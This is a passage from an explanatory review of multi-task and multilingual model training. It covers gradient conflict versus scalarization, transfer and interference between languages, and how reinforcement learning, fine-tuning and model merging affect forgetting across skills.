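In *ForkMerge* (2023), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested whether gradient conflict goes with worse results. They took an image classifier partway through training on DomainNet and chose one style, paintings or doodles, as the target. They made a single training step on the target together with the other styles, and compared the effect on validation accuracy with the effect of training on the target alone. Negative transfer, where adding the other styles lowers accuracy on the target, was only weakly related to gradient conflict and was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

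Next, they replaced the other styles with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and saw a similar pattern. Weight decay often pulls against the target's gradient. This stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely, which is why developers use it. Another task can do the same, so it may improve accuracy on new images even though it slows progress on the target's training loss.

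Jiang and colleagues found a better explanation in how closely the training mixture resembled the test images. For paintings, accuracy rose with a moderate amount of training on other styles, which made the mixture more like the test images, and fell with too much, which made it less like them. For doodles, any amount made the mixture less like the test images, and no weighting of the other styles helped. This evidence comes from one network and two targets.

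In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) compared training on one task with joint training on several, using image and language benchmarks. Joint training usually ended with a higher training loss on each task, yet some tasks did better on new data. In one benchmark with 20 small image-classification tasks, joint training raised accuracy on large herbivores by 3.9 points and lowered it on fruit and vegetables by 8.8 points. The gaps appeared within a few passes through the data, between models with the same training loss, so incomplete optimization can't have caused them.

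They then trained three of those tasks alongside randomly chosen partners. More gradient conflict was associated with worse values on several measures of training progress, but had almost no relation to final accuracy. One of the three tasks, fish classification, reached its highest accuracy with the partners whose gradients agreed least with its own.

The same researchers had found a hint of this earlier, in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022). They fine-tuned the language model T5 on several tasks, with and without a label in the prompt identifying the task. Leaving out the label slightly reduced the conflict late in training, but the model scored lower on all nine measures. A plausible reason is that the model has less information to distinguish the tasks without the label, so it processes them more similarly.

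Training losses also don't measure abilities that the training data leave out. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with their block-by-block version of the shortest-vector method. The table gives average scores over the eight training languages.

| Model | Reading comprehension, before | After | Mathematics, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8 | 56.4 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
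| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 72.2 | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.8 | 77.9 | 44.5 | 50.0 |

Three of the four models got worse at reading comprehension. If we count the two skills as the parties, only the first row is a Pareto improvement. The method did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered Qwen3 8B's reading score to 75.3. However, it could protect only the parties whose losses it was given.

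### The dispute over scalarization

If conflict between gradients were the main obstacle to improving every task, methods that avoid it should give better models than scalarization, which trains on one weighted sum of the losses. Many researchers expected this around 2020, the year Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against another task's gradient, then averages the results. In the two-parameter example, a PCGrad step lowers loss 1 by 0.22 and loss 2 by 1.95 per unit of distance, whereas a step against the average of the original gradients raises loss 1.

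Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on the practical benefit of these methods. Xin and colleagues trained translation models with several of them, and every result lay on the trade-off curve already obtained by scalarization, which minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, with different fixed weights. In most runs, the methods' implicit language weights barely changed. For French and Romanian, the methods ended up near equal weights and did clearly worse on test sentences than the best fixed weights.

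Xin and colleagues also suggested why earlier papers had reported gains. Choosing the learning rate from a coarse list of three values made final scores vary six to seven times as much as rerunning the same setup with different random seeds. A new method can therefore seem better just because its authors tuned the alternative less carefully. The second study, by Vitaly Kurin and colleagues, found that equal weights with standard regularization (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay) matched the specialized methods on popular benchmarks. Kurin and colleagues suggested that the specialized methods work partly as regularization.

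Royer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the following year. In each of DomainNet's six styles, a small network trained on the plain average of the losses beat the same network trained with PCGrad, a conflict-avoiding method, by 2.2 to 5.2 points. Replacing the PCGrad model with the plain one would have been a Pareto improvement. Royer and colleagues caution that PCGrad was not designed for this kind of data. On CelebA, the average scores of seven training methods, some conflict-avoiding and some not, were all within about 0.1 points of one another.

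Replacing equal weights with weights found by searching for the best average raised the DomainNet average from 46.8 to 48.0. But accuracy fell from 20.5 to 19.5 on infographics and from 46.6 to 45.0 on sketches, so the change was not a Pareto improvement.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest theoretical case for using a shared direction. Suppose only four models are available, with these losses for two parties: (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7). The third is Pareto-optimal, but minimizing a weighted sum of the losses never selects it. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the first two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. A developer whose current model is the fourth could help both parties by moving to the third. Minimizing a weighted sum would instead lead to the first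 or second, which would raise one party's loss from 0.7 to 1.

Hu and colleagues proved that such gaps are common in small linear networks in which the tasks share a layer of *q* units. They analysed two cases, *q* = 1 and *q* one less than the number of tasks. In both, scalarization can reach every Pareto-optimal model only if the tasks' best predictors meet a strict condition, and the chance that random predictors meet it shrinks very rapidly as tasks are added. In an experiment on predicting the forces in a robot arm, they tried 100,000 random sets of weights for three tasks. The results clustered around models that did well on one or two tasks, while the shortest-vector method found more balanced models.

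As Hu and colleagues note, these results don't contradict the experiments of Xin and colleagues. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one model has the lowest possible training loss on every task, and any positive weighting of the task losses leads to it. Hu and colleagues expect the same of any sufficiently wide network. The gaps they describe therefore mainly affect models with too little capacity. Another remedy is to choose between two models at random for each input. In the four-model example, an even mixture of the first two gives each party an average loss of 0.5 rather than 0.6.

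Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly still treated scalarization as the baseline to beat. *AutoScale* (2025) uses measures such as gradient conflict to compare sets of weights that perform well with sets that perform badly. It uses such measures to guide the choice of weights, not to alter the gradients. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) warns that methods for resolving conflict "can even harm performance". In pre-training, Li, Deng and colleagues found that PCGrad performed about as well as plain mixing because there were few conflicts to remove.

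Hoang and colleagues provide the main recent evidence for avoiding conflict. On average in the training languages, their methods scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than fine-tuning with the languages balanced in every batch. They didn't compare their methods with scalarization using tuned weights, which tended to outperform earlier methods for avoiding conflict. But tuning gets harder as groups or objectives are added, because the number of possible weightings grows exponentially. Avoiding conflict may therefore be a practical way to find a decent compromise among dozens of languages, even if some set of fixed weights would do equally well.

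### What gradient conflict can show

If no two gradients conflict and none is zero, a small enough step against their plain average lowers every training loss. Some direction can lower every loss even when every pair conflicts, as with three gradients of equal length, each 110 degrees from the other two. No direction does so in the earlier example, where the angles are 120 degrees. The length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients distinguishes these cases, which a count of conflicting pairs can't do, but it applies only to small steps and training loss.

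A high conflict rate is therefore weak evidence that no Pareto-improving update exists. Even when further small steps would do little to help everyone, the developer could still try a larger model, new data or a different starting point. The developer would have to score the result for each party to find out whether it helps everyone.

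## How tasks and languages interfere when they share a model

Researchers have measured interference most systematically for languages. They train one model on several languages and a separate model on each one, then test them all on the same text. Negative transfer means the shared model does worse on a language than that language's own model, and positive transfer means it does better.

Languages are well suited to sharing a model because the language of a text is usually clear from the text itself. So when languages interfere, the cause is probably a limit on the model, the data or the training, rather than a real disagreement like the one between users who want different answers to the same prompt.

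### Why sharing can hurt

One cause of interference is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and the more it uses for Turkish grammar, the fewer it has for Korean. Interference can also occur when a developer adds a language without training for longer, because the other languages then get less training. Tasks can also need incompatible *features*, the patterns a network computes from its input. Training then pulls the shared parameters in different directions, which can show up as gradient conflict.

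A researcher can test whether limited capacity causes interference by keeping the data for each language fixed and changing the size of the model. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) does this for models that process text as images. Adding languages lowered the scores of the four original languages on all five benchmarks, although those languages had as much data and computation as before. With a larger model, the scores on all five rose above their original levels.

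In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated dilution, the reduction in other languages' training text, from the other effects of adding English. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the average loss in the other languages stayed roughly level until English took up about 40% of the data, then rose. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added to that, their loss hardly changed, even with English at 60% of the mixture, so the harm in the first case came mainly from English displacing other text.

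How well a model learns one language depends on which other languages it is trained on. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of equal size on equal amounts of data, half of it Chinese. The other half was almost all Spanish for one model and almost all Japanese for the other. The model with more Japanese did substantially better on Chinese, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the vocabulary that Chinese and Japanese share. The comparison shows that Spanish helped Chinese less than Japanese did, but not that Spanish harmed it.

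### Measuring pairs of languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of this kind. It covers 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and includes a matrix of transfer scores for 38 languages.

The score for a pair compares two models with 2 billion parameters. One trains on 42 billion tokens of the target language. The other trains on an even mixture of the target language and a partner until it reaches the same test loss in the target language. If it needs *d* billion tokens in total, the score is

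2 − *d*/42.

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens. Half of those were in the target language, so it needed exactly as much target text as the monolingual model. A positive score means that text in the partner language replaced some of the target text. A negative score means that the bilingual model needed extra target text to make up for being shared between two languages.

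The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. On the scale of the formula, this gives:

| Score | Total tokens needed (billions) | Target-language tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 21 |
| 0 | 84 | 42 |
| −0.23 (average, same script) | 94 | 47 |
| −0.39 (average, different scripts) | 100 | 50 |

On average, a model shared by two languages with different scripts needs about 20% more target text than a monolingual model. This penalty is fairly mild, since two separate models have twice as many parameters in total as one shared model. If both languages scored zero, the shared model would match both separate models with the same total training and half the parameters.

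Some languages can have positive transfer scores even when the average is negative. Longpre and colleagues found notable positive transfer among Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, between Swedish and Norwegian, and between Indonesian and Malay. But Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language considered.

Training two languages together is a Pareto improvement over training them separately only if both gain, and one language's gain poorly predicts the other's. Across all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11. Related languages with a common script, such as French and Spanish, were more symmetric, so mutual gains are probably concentrated among close relatives.

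Most scores in the matrix are predicted. Longpre and colleagues trained 45 bilingual models, one for each pair of ten languages, which gave 90 directional scores. Their appendix also reports 90, although the main text says 80. They estimated the other scores from experiments that took less compute, in which they fine-tuned an existing multilingual model on one language and tracked its loss on the others. In cross-validation, the estimates explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

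All ten languages have a medium or large amount of text online, so the estimates may be less reliable for languages such as Pashto, which have much less. The share of positive entries in the full matrix of 1,444 would be based mostly on predictions.

### A matrix with one positive entry

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, measured every pair directly. The team, most of it at Meta, used 83 languages and small *encoders*, models that turn text into numerical representations instead of writing new text. Covering every language and every pair takes 83 monolingual and 3,403 bilingual models. The score for language A when trained with B is

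(loss on A alone − loss on A with B) / loss on A alone,

so an increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 gives −0.1.

Each pair of languages has a score in each direction, and all but one of the 6,806 scores were negative. The exception was Bosnian, which gained slightly from training with Croatian. Croatian didn't gain from Bosnian, so no two languages both gained from training together.

The study's design makes this result much more likely. The encoders had only two layers, compared with 12 or 24 in standard ones. Alastruey and colleagues chose them partly to make thousands of runs feasible and partly to amplify the effects of mixing languages. Every model also trained for 10,000 steps, whether it had one language or two. With equal amounts of text in each language, a bilingual model therefore gets about half as much training in the target language as the monolingual model it is compared with.

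Under these conditions, a language pair would need a score of 1 on the *ATLAS* scale to break even, because the bilingual model would have to reach the same loss with half the target text. A pair that scores 0.5 has strong positive transfer by the *ATLAS* definition but would count as interference in the Interference Matrix. The two studies therefore disagree less than their counts suggest.

Alastruey and colleagues then trained 24-layer encoders on more data and tested them on classifying users' requests by intent. The table gives accuracy in percent for three target languages. The partner languages were chosen because they had caused either little or much interference in the small models. The columns for one partner show the average of two models.

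| Target language | Alone | One mild partner | One harmful partner | Four mild partners | Four harmful partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.8 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| Burmese | 52.9 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 46.5 |
| Dutch | 44.6 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |

All 18 mixed models did worse on the target language than the monolingual model, both on this test and on a second one. Deeper models still showed interference. But every model again trained for 100,000 steps, so a model with five languages got only about a fifth of its training in each.

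The number of partners mattered more than which ones they were. Going from one partner to four lowered scores by 3.7 to 6.4 points, while choosing four mild partners rather than four harmful ones changed scores by less than half a point. Dilution would produce this pattern, but so might the capacity that extra languages take up.

Both studies found less interference between languages with a common script. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such languages share pieces of words, which the model has to learn only once. Results from the image-reading models support this explanation. These models have no vocabulary of word pieces, and adding languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as adding languages in new scripts.

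### The curse of multilinguality

Alexis Conneau and colleagues described the *curse of multilinguality* in 2020. When a developer adds languages to a model of fixed size, performance at first improves on languages with little text, because the model can apply what it learns from the others. Beyond some number of languages, performance falls on all of them.

Later studies disagree about how serious the curse is. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examines models that convert informal spelling to standard spelling in ten languages. For most of these languages, the best model was trained on one to four languages, and more data did not make up for the harm from adding others. The experiments used only one model size.

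Foroutan and colleagues found almost no curse of multilinguality in models with 3 billion parameters. They gave English 40 billion tokens and divided another 60 billion among the remaining languages. When those languages kept their natural proportions, most of the added ones had very little text, and the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 total languages. When the researchers sampled rare languages more heavily, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707 over the same range. They attribute the harm from heavier sampling to noisy text in the rare languages.

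A formula from *ATLAS* helps to reconcile these results. For *K* languages in equal proportions, a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens per language has a loss of about

*L*∞ + *A* *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* *K*^−0.04 / *D*^β,

where *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited size, which grows with the number of languages. The last term is the loss due to limited data. It shrinks slightly as languages are added, because they help one another.

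Suppose a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the model size and the data per language the same. The size term rises by about 16% and the data term falls by about 5%. In a small model the size term is large, so the loss rises. In a big enough model, the fall in the data term can cancel the rise in the size term. If the developer instead keeps the total data fixed, each language gets a quarter as much. The published results imply a β of about 0.15, so the data term would then also rise by roughly 16%. Studies that use very small models or fix the total data are therefore more likely to find interference.

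Languages may also need little capacity in principle. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, consider how a model could represent words or texts from many languages as vectors. They require meanings to have the same pattern of similarities in every language, and a word to be closer to its translations than to any word with another meaning.

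Their construction joins two vectors, one for the meaning and one for the language. The language vectors must be distinct but close enough that translations stay close. The number of such vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

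The proof assumes that every language expresses the same concepts. It also covers only how representations are arranged, but a model has to store much more, such as each language's grammar. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training finds the arrangement either. Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, and in four of them every measure of the representations got worse as languages were added. The set-ups that avoided this were generally the ones that kept plenty of text for the languages being tested.

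### The price of adding languages

The *ATLAS* formula also gives the cheapest way to add languages without raising the loss. If the original model used its computation efficiently, the developer should bring the size term and the data term back to their old values separately. When the number of languages grows by a factor *r*, the size term stays the same if

*A*(*rK*)^0.11 / *N*′^α = *A* *K*^0.11 / *N*^α, so *N*′/*N* = *r*^(0.11/α).

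Longpre and colleagues calculate that covering four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total data, which leaves each language with 32% less text. In a later summary, also titled *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) report that covering twice as many languages requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much data.

Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times data, so quadrupling the number of languages in a shared model takes about 3.8 times as much computation. Going from one language to four with separate models would take four times as much computation and four times as many parameters in total. By this estimate, sharing a model saves little training computation but makes the finished system much smaller.

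The formula describes the average across languages mixed in equal proportions. Fits to eight individual languages gave similar constants, but some languages could still do worse when a developer follows the rule. The models used for the fits had at most 8 billion parameters. Interference between difficult pairs weakened as models grew, and it may be weaker still in the much larger models that companies deploy.

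A separate model may not be a realistic alternative for a language with little text. Longpre and colleagues compared training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on one language with fine-tuning a multilingual model on that language. Training from scratch did better only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Their dataset has 7.9 billion distinct tokens of Hindi, so reaching even the lower figure would take about 18 passes through the Hindi text. Swahili has only 0.77 billion, so it would take nearly 190 passes.

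### Tasks that are not languages

Trevor Standley and colleagues ran an influential early study of which computer-vision tasks to train together. According to Kang (2025) in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, they found that many tasks that seem related do worse when trained jointly.

Kang tested the same idea on three properties of metal alloys: electrical resistance, hardness, and whether the alloy forms a glass. Although all three depend on the atoms in the alloy, a shared network that also learned how the tasks relate predicted resistance and hardness less accurately than separate networks did. The share of the variation that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.84 for resistance and from 0.83 to 0.69 for hardness. For glass formation, the result depended on the measure. The shared network found 72% of the glass-forming alloys, compared with 62% for the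 separate network, but was slightly worse overall at ranking alloys by their chance of forming a glass.

The data covered about 52,000 alloys for resistance but only 800 for hardness. Kang also tried PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of gradients, and the hardness score rose to 0.86, above that of the separate network. The test set had only 120 alloys for hardness, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, with the same data and partner tasks, sharing a model went from hurting the hardness predictions to helping them. Negative transfer can therefore result from how a developer trains the shared model.

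### Sharing a model and updating one

All these scores compare joint training with separate training, so they measure how much sharing a model hurts performance. They don't measure how often an update to an existing shared model would improve every task and language at once, since a language can gain from an update and still do worse than it would with separate training.

Heavy interference can be a sign that updates that improve every task or language at once are easy to find. If a shared model does badly because each language had too little training, training it for longer may help them all. If the model is too small, a larger one may help them all, as with the models that read text as images. Incompatible features are harder to fix, because more training or parameters may not be enough.

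Two of the studies did change an existing model. In one experiment, Foroutan and colleagues trained a model on English alone for the first quarter of the run, then added the other languages. The loss on English rose after the switch and later recovered, so a developer who stopped training before the recovery would have seen English performance get worse.

The fine-tuning runs behind Longpre and colleagues' estimated scores came closer to testing updates. They took a model trained on 420 languages, continued training it on one language at a time, and recorded the change in loss for the others. They used these changes to predict transfer between pairs of languages and did not count the runs that left every language unharmed. Such a count would probably underestimate how often an update can avoid harm, because a developer who wanted to protect the other languages would keep some of their text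 in the training data.

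## What training on one skill does to the others

Training a model on one skill can change its scores on all the others. Forgetting is a drop in the score on an old skill compared with the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that the training started from. Researchers call severe cases *catastrophic forgetting*.

How much a model forgets depends partly on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the desired responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code on test cases. Training then makes correct answers more likely.

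Most recent studies use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model.

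### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems. They applied both to Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba that had not yet been fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on all 12 benchmarks, eight of which had nothing to do with mathematics. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained two versions on correct solutions from a larger model, one on solutions with long reasoning and the other on solutions without it. Each version scored lower than the base model on seven of the 12 benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format, the base model scored 69.2, compared with 70.0 after reinforcement learning and about 42 after either kind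 of supervised fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use. They compared models that did equally well on the new task, since a method might cause less forgetting simply because the model learns less. As models improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but dropped substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

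The explanation they propose is that reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. Many tasks have several acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones the model already tends to give. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whichever answers are in the dataset, even if it would rarely have given them. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

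KL = Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)],

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer *y*. They average it over prompts from the new task.

One experiment asks a model to name handwritten digits, and accepts any even digit as correct if the picture shows an even one. Suppose the old model sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with 0.3 and "7" with 0.2. One new model might give these answers probabilities of 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, and another 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the old model is 0.43 for the first and 2.20 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution, while training on a dataset that happens to label the picture "8" produces the second.

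A simple curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in the digit experiment, and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then constructed the set of correct labels closest to the old digit model's own answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers the model is trained towards, and a developer could get some of it in supervised fine-tuning by choosing correct answers close to the model's own. But the divergence is a single number measured on the new task, so it can't show which old skill will suffer.

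### Nine benchmarks before and after

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) has the most useful before-and-after scores. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million supervised examples, including mathematics, science, code, chat and agent conversations. From that checkpoint, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of five skills: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over several steps. They also trained one model on all five jointly. The table compares each result with the supervised checkpoint on nine benchmarks, two for each of the first four skills and one for tool use.

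| Reinforcement learning on | Benchmarks raised | Smallest rise (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 of 9 | 0.27 | none |
| Coding | 8 of 9 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Science | 7 of 9 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Instruction following | 9 of 9 | 0.50 | none |
| Agent tasks | 9 of 9 | 0.23 | none |
| All five jointly | 9 of 9 | 1.43 | none |

Across the five single-skill runs, 42 of the 45 published scores rose, but this count ignores noise. Seven of the rises and all three falls were smaller than one point, and the researchers ran five of the nine benchmarks only once per model. Even if training had no effect on a skill, its score would still rise about half the time. Mathematics training raised all nine scores, but the tool-use score rose only from 50.05 to 50.32.

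It is safer to conclude that no run clearly harmed any of the nine, and that the benefits often reached other skills. Instruction-following training raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 56.0 to 67.8. Mathematics training raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 42.7 to 58.5, while science training raised it only to 53.8. The joint run is the strongest case of a Pareto improvement, because every score rose by at least 1.43 points.

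Results on individual problems were more mixed. The researchers compared the joint model with the mathematics specialist on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 attempts per problem. According to the text, the joint model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three, but the published success rates give 12, nine and nine. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because one success in 64 is 1.6 percentage points. Either way, there were large differences in both directions. On one problem the success rate was 5% for the specialist and 55% for the joint model, and on another it was 81% for the specialist and 58% for the joint model.

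Replacing the mathematics specialist with the joint model would raise scores on eight of the nine benchmarks but lower GPQA-Diamond from 58.5 to 53.6. So although the joint model is a Pareto improvement on the supervised checkpoint, it is not one on the specialist.

The result also depends on which skills count. The researchers had each model judge its own solutions, in one test from the final answer alone and in another from the reasoning alone. After joint training, the average score for judging from the reasoning fell from 83.3 to 58.1. Anyone who counts this ability as a party would have to say that joint training made one party much worse off. Agent training, by contrast, raised all eight judging scores as well as all nine benchmarks. (The models judged different material, since each one had written its own solutions.)

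### Merging specialists

A developer can also train specialists separately and then combine them. One way is to add up the changes that training made to the weights. If θ₀ is the list of weights at the shared starting checkpoint and θ₁, …, θ₅ are those of the specialists, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + λ₅(θ₅ − θ₀),

where the developer chooses the λs. Setting each λ to 1/5 gives the plain average of the specialists. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the average beat the starting checkpoint on all nine benchmarks but lost much of what the specialists had gained. It scored 67.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 77.7 for the mathematics specialist, probably because averaging keeps only a fifth of each specialist's change.

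TIES-merging drops the specialists' smallest weight changes and, where specialists moved the same weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the prevailing direction. The merged model scored 81.2 on AIME 2024 and also beat the agent specialist at tool use. Distillation instead trains a new model to imitate the relevant specialist on each kind of prompt. The version with the highest average score beat the best specialist on five benchmarks, tied on one and fell short on three, by at most 3.3 points.

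All eight merging methods the researchers tried outperformed the supervised checkpoint on all nine benchmarks. One likely reason is that the specialists' changes were fairly compatible. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, any two specialists had changed many of the same weights, on average in slightly similar directions.

Joint training took 58% as much computing time as training the specialists and distilling them. But once the specialists exist, a developer who wants an update that harms no skill can test many sets of λs without further training. Testing is still necessary because merging can harm a skill. Combining the coding and mathematics specialists by TIES-merging, for example, lowered the score on one coding benchmark from 65.0 to 60.4.

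### When skills don't help each other

Training on one skill improves some other skills more than others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues introduced Guru, a collection of problems in six areas. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each area, separately and together. The models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science after training in other areas. For logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables, they improved much only when trained on problems from the same area. Mixed training worked about as well as single-area training, and sometimes better.

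Training mainly on the harder mathematics problems gave a higher score on AIME 2024 than training on all of them (21.7 versus 15.8), but a lower score on HumanEval, a test of basic programming (73.1 versus 82.3). Accuracy on HumanEval dropped sharply after about 100 of the 200 training steps, and a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the drop.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, studied what happens when one round of training follows another. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. In the first round, training on any one of these skills raised the scores on all four. They then trained each of the four resulting models on each of the other three skills, and the first skill got worse in nine of the 12 combinations. The largest loss was in science, where accuracy fell from 38.3% to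 25.4% after training on mathematics.

The order of training made a large difference. Training on mathematics and then science gave accuracies of 83.3% and 40.8%, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. Earlier training can also make a later skill harder to learn. When the model trained on logic last, after science and mathematics, it reached 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% when it trained on logic alone. Mixing the three sets of problems gave 95.4% on logic, and better results in mathematics and science than training in that sequence.

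In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a finished model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on four skills in turn, then briefly trained it on mathematics again.

| Latest training | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
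| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Mathematics again | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

Every round of training lowered at least one score, although the only loss in the first round was 0.04 points. Yet after the fourth round, the model was better than the released model at all four skills, which is a Pareto improvement. A rule that allowed no loss from one version to the next would have rejected the first round. Ding and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the loss of 6.6 points in mathematics during question-answering training is harder to dismiss as noise.

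That loss occurred even though the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost perpendicular when Ding and colleagues measured them during joint training. The neurons that changed most during training also differed considerably between the two skills. But the model used many of the same neurons to answer both kinds of question, so a change made for one could disrupt the other. The researchers scored parts of the network by how much both skills used them, how much question-answering training had changed them and whether the two skills had pushed them in different directions. Undoing the changes in the highest-scoring parts recovered 57% of the loss in mathematics and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. A small change to the trained model therefore gave a much better balance between the skills, which ordinary training had not reached.

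Reinforcement learning on one task can also lower performance on many others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model from Meta, in one simulated environment at a time. The four environments were a shopping site, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory. In seven runs, success in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 percentage points, but 16 of the 18 scores in other environments fell. For example, training on the shopping site reduced success at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%.

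Some of the runs began with supervised fine-tuning on every environment except the puzzle. This stage reduced later forgetting in the three covered environments but increased it on the puzzle. After training on the shopping site, success at the puzzle rose from 12.5% to 12.8% without the supervised stage but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. The broad supervised training in *To Mix or To Merge* may be one reason reinforcement learning on a single skill did so little harm to the others there.

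### Why an unfinished model has more room to improve

The starting checkpoint seems to matter a lot. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five versions of reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, four of the five improved all four skills. Starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned, none did, because all five made the model worse at following instructions and two also made it worse at coding. The smallest losses in instruction following were about one prompt in 300, and the two models also differ in size and design, so this comparison alone can't establish how much the starting checkpoint matters.

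Counting the runs in the other studies gives a similar picture. The table covers only reinforcement learning and again ignores noise.

| Starting model | Training data | Runs that raised every score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | One skill | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mixture | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised fine-tuning | One skill | 3 of 5 |
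| Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised fine-tuning | Mixture | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after training on one skill | A second skill | At most 3 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after brief agent training | One environment | 0 of 7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | One skill | 0 of 4 |
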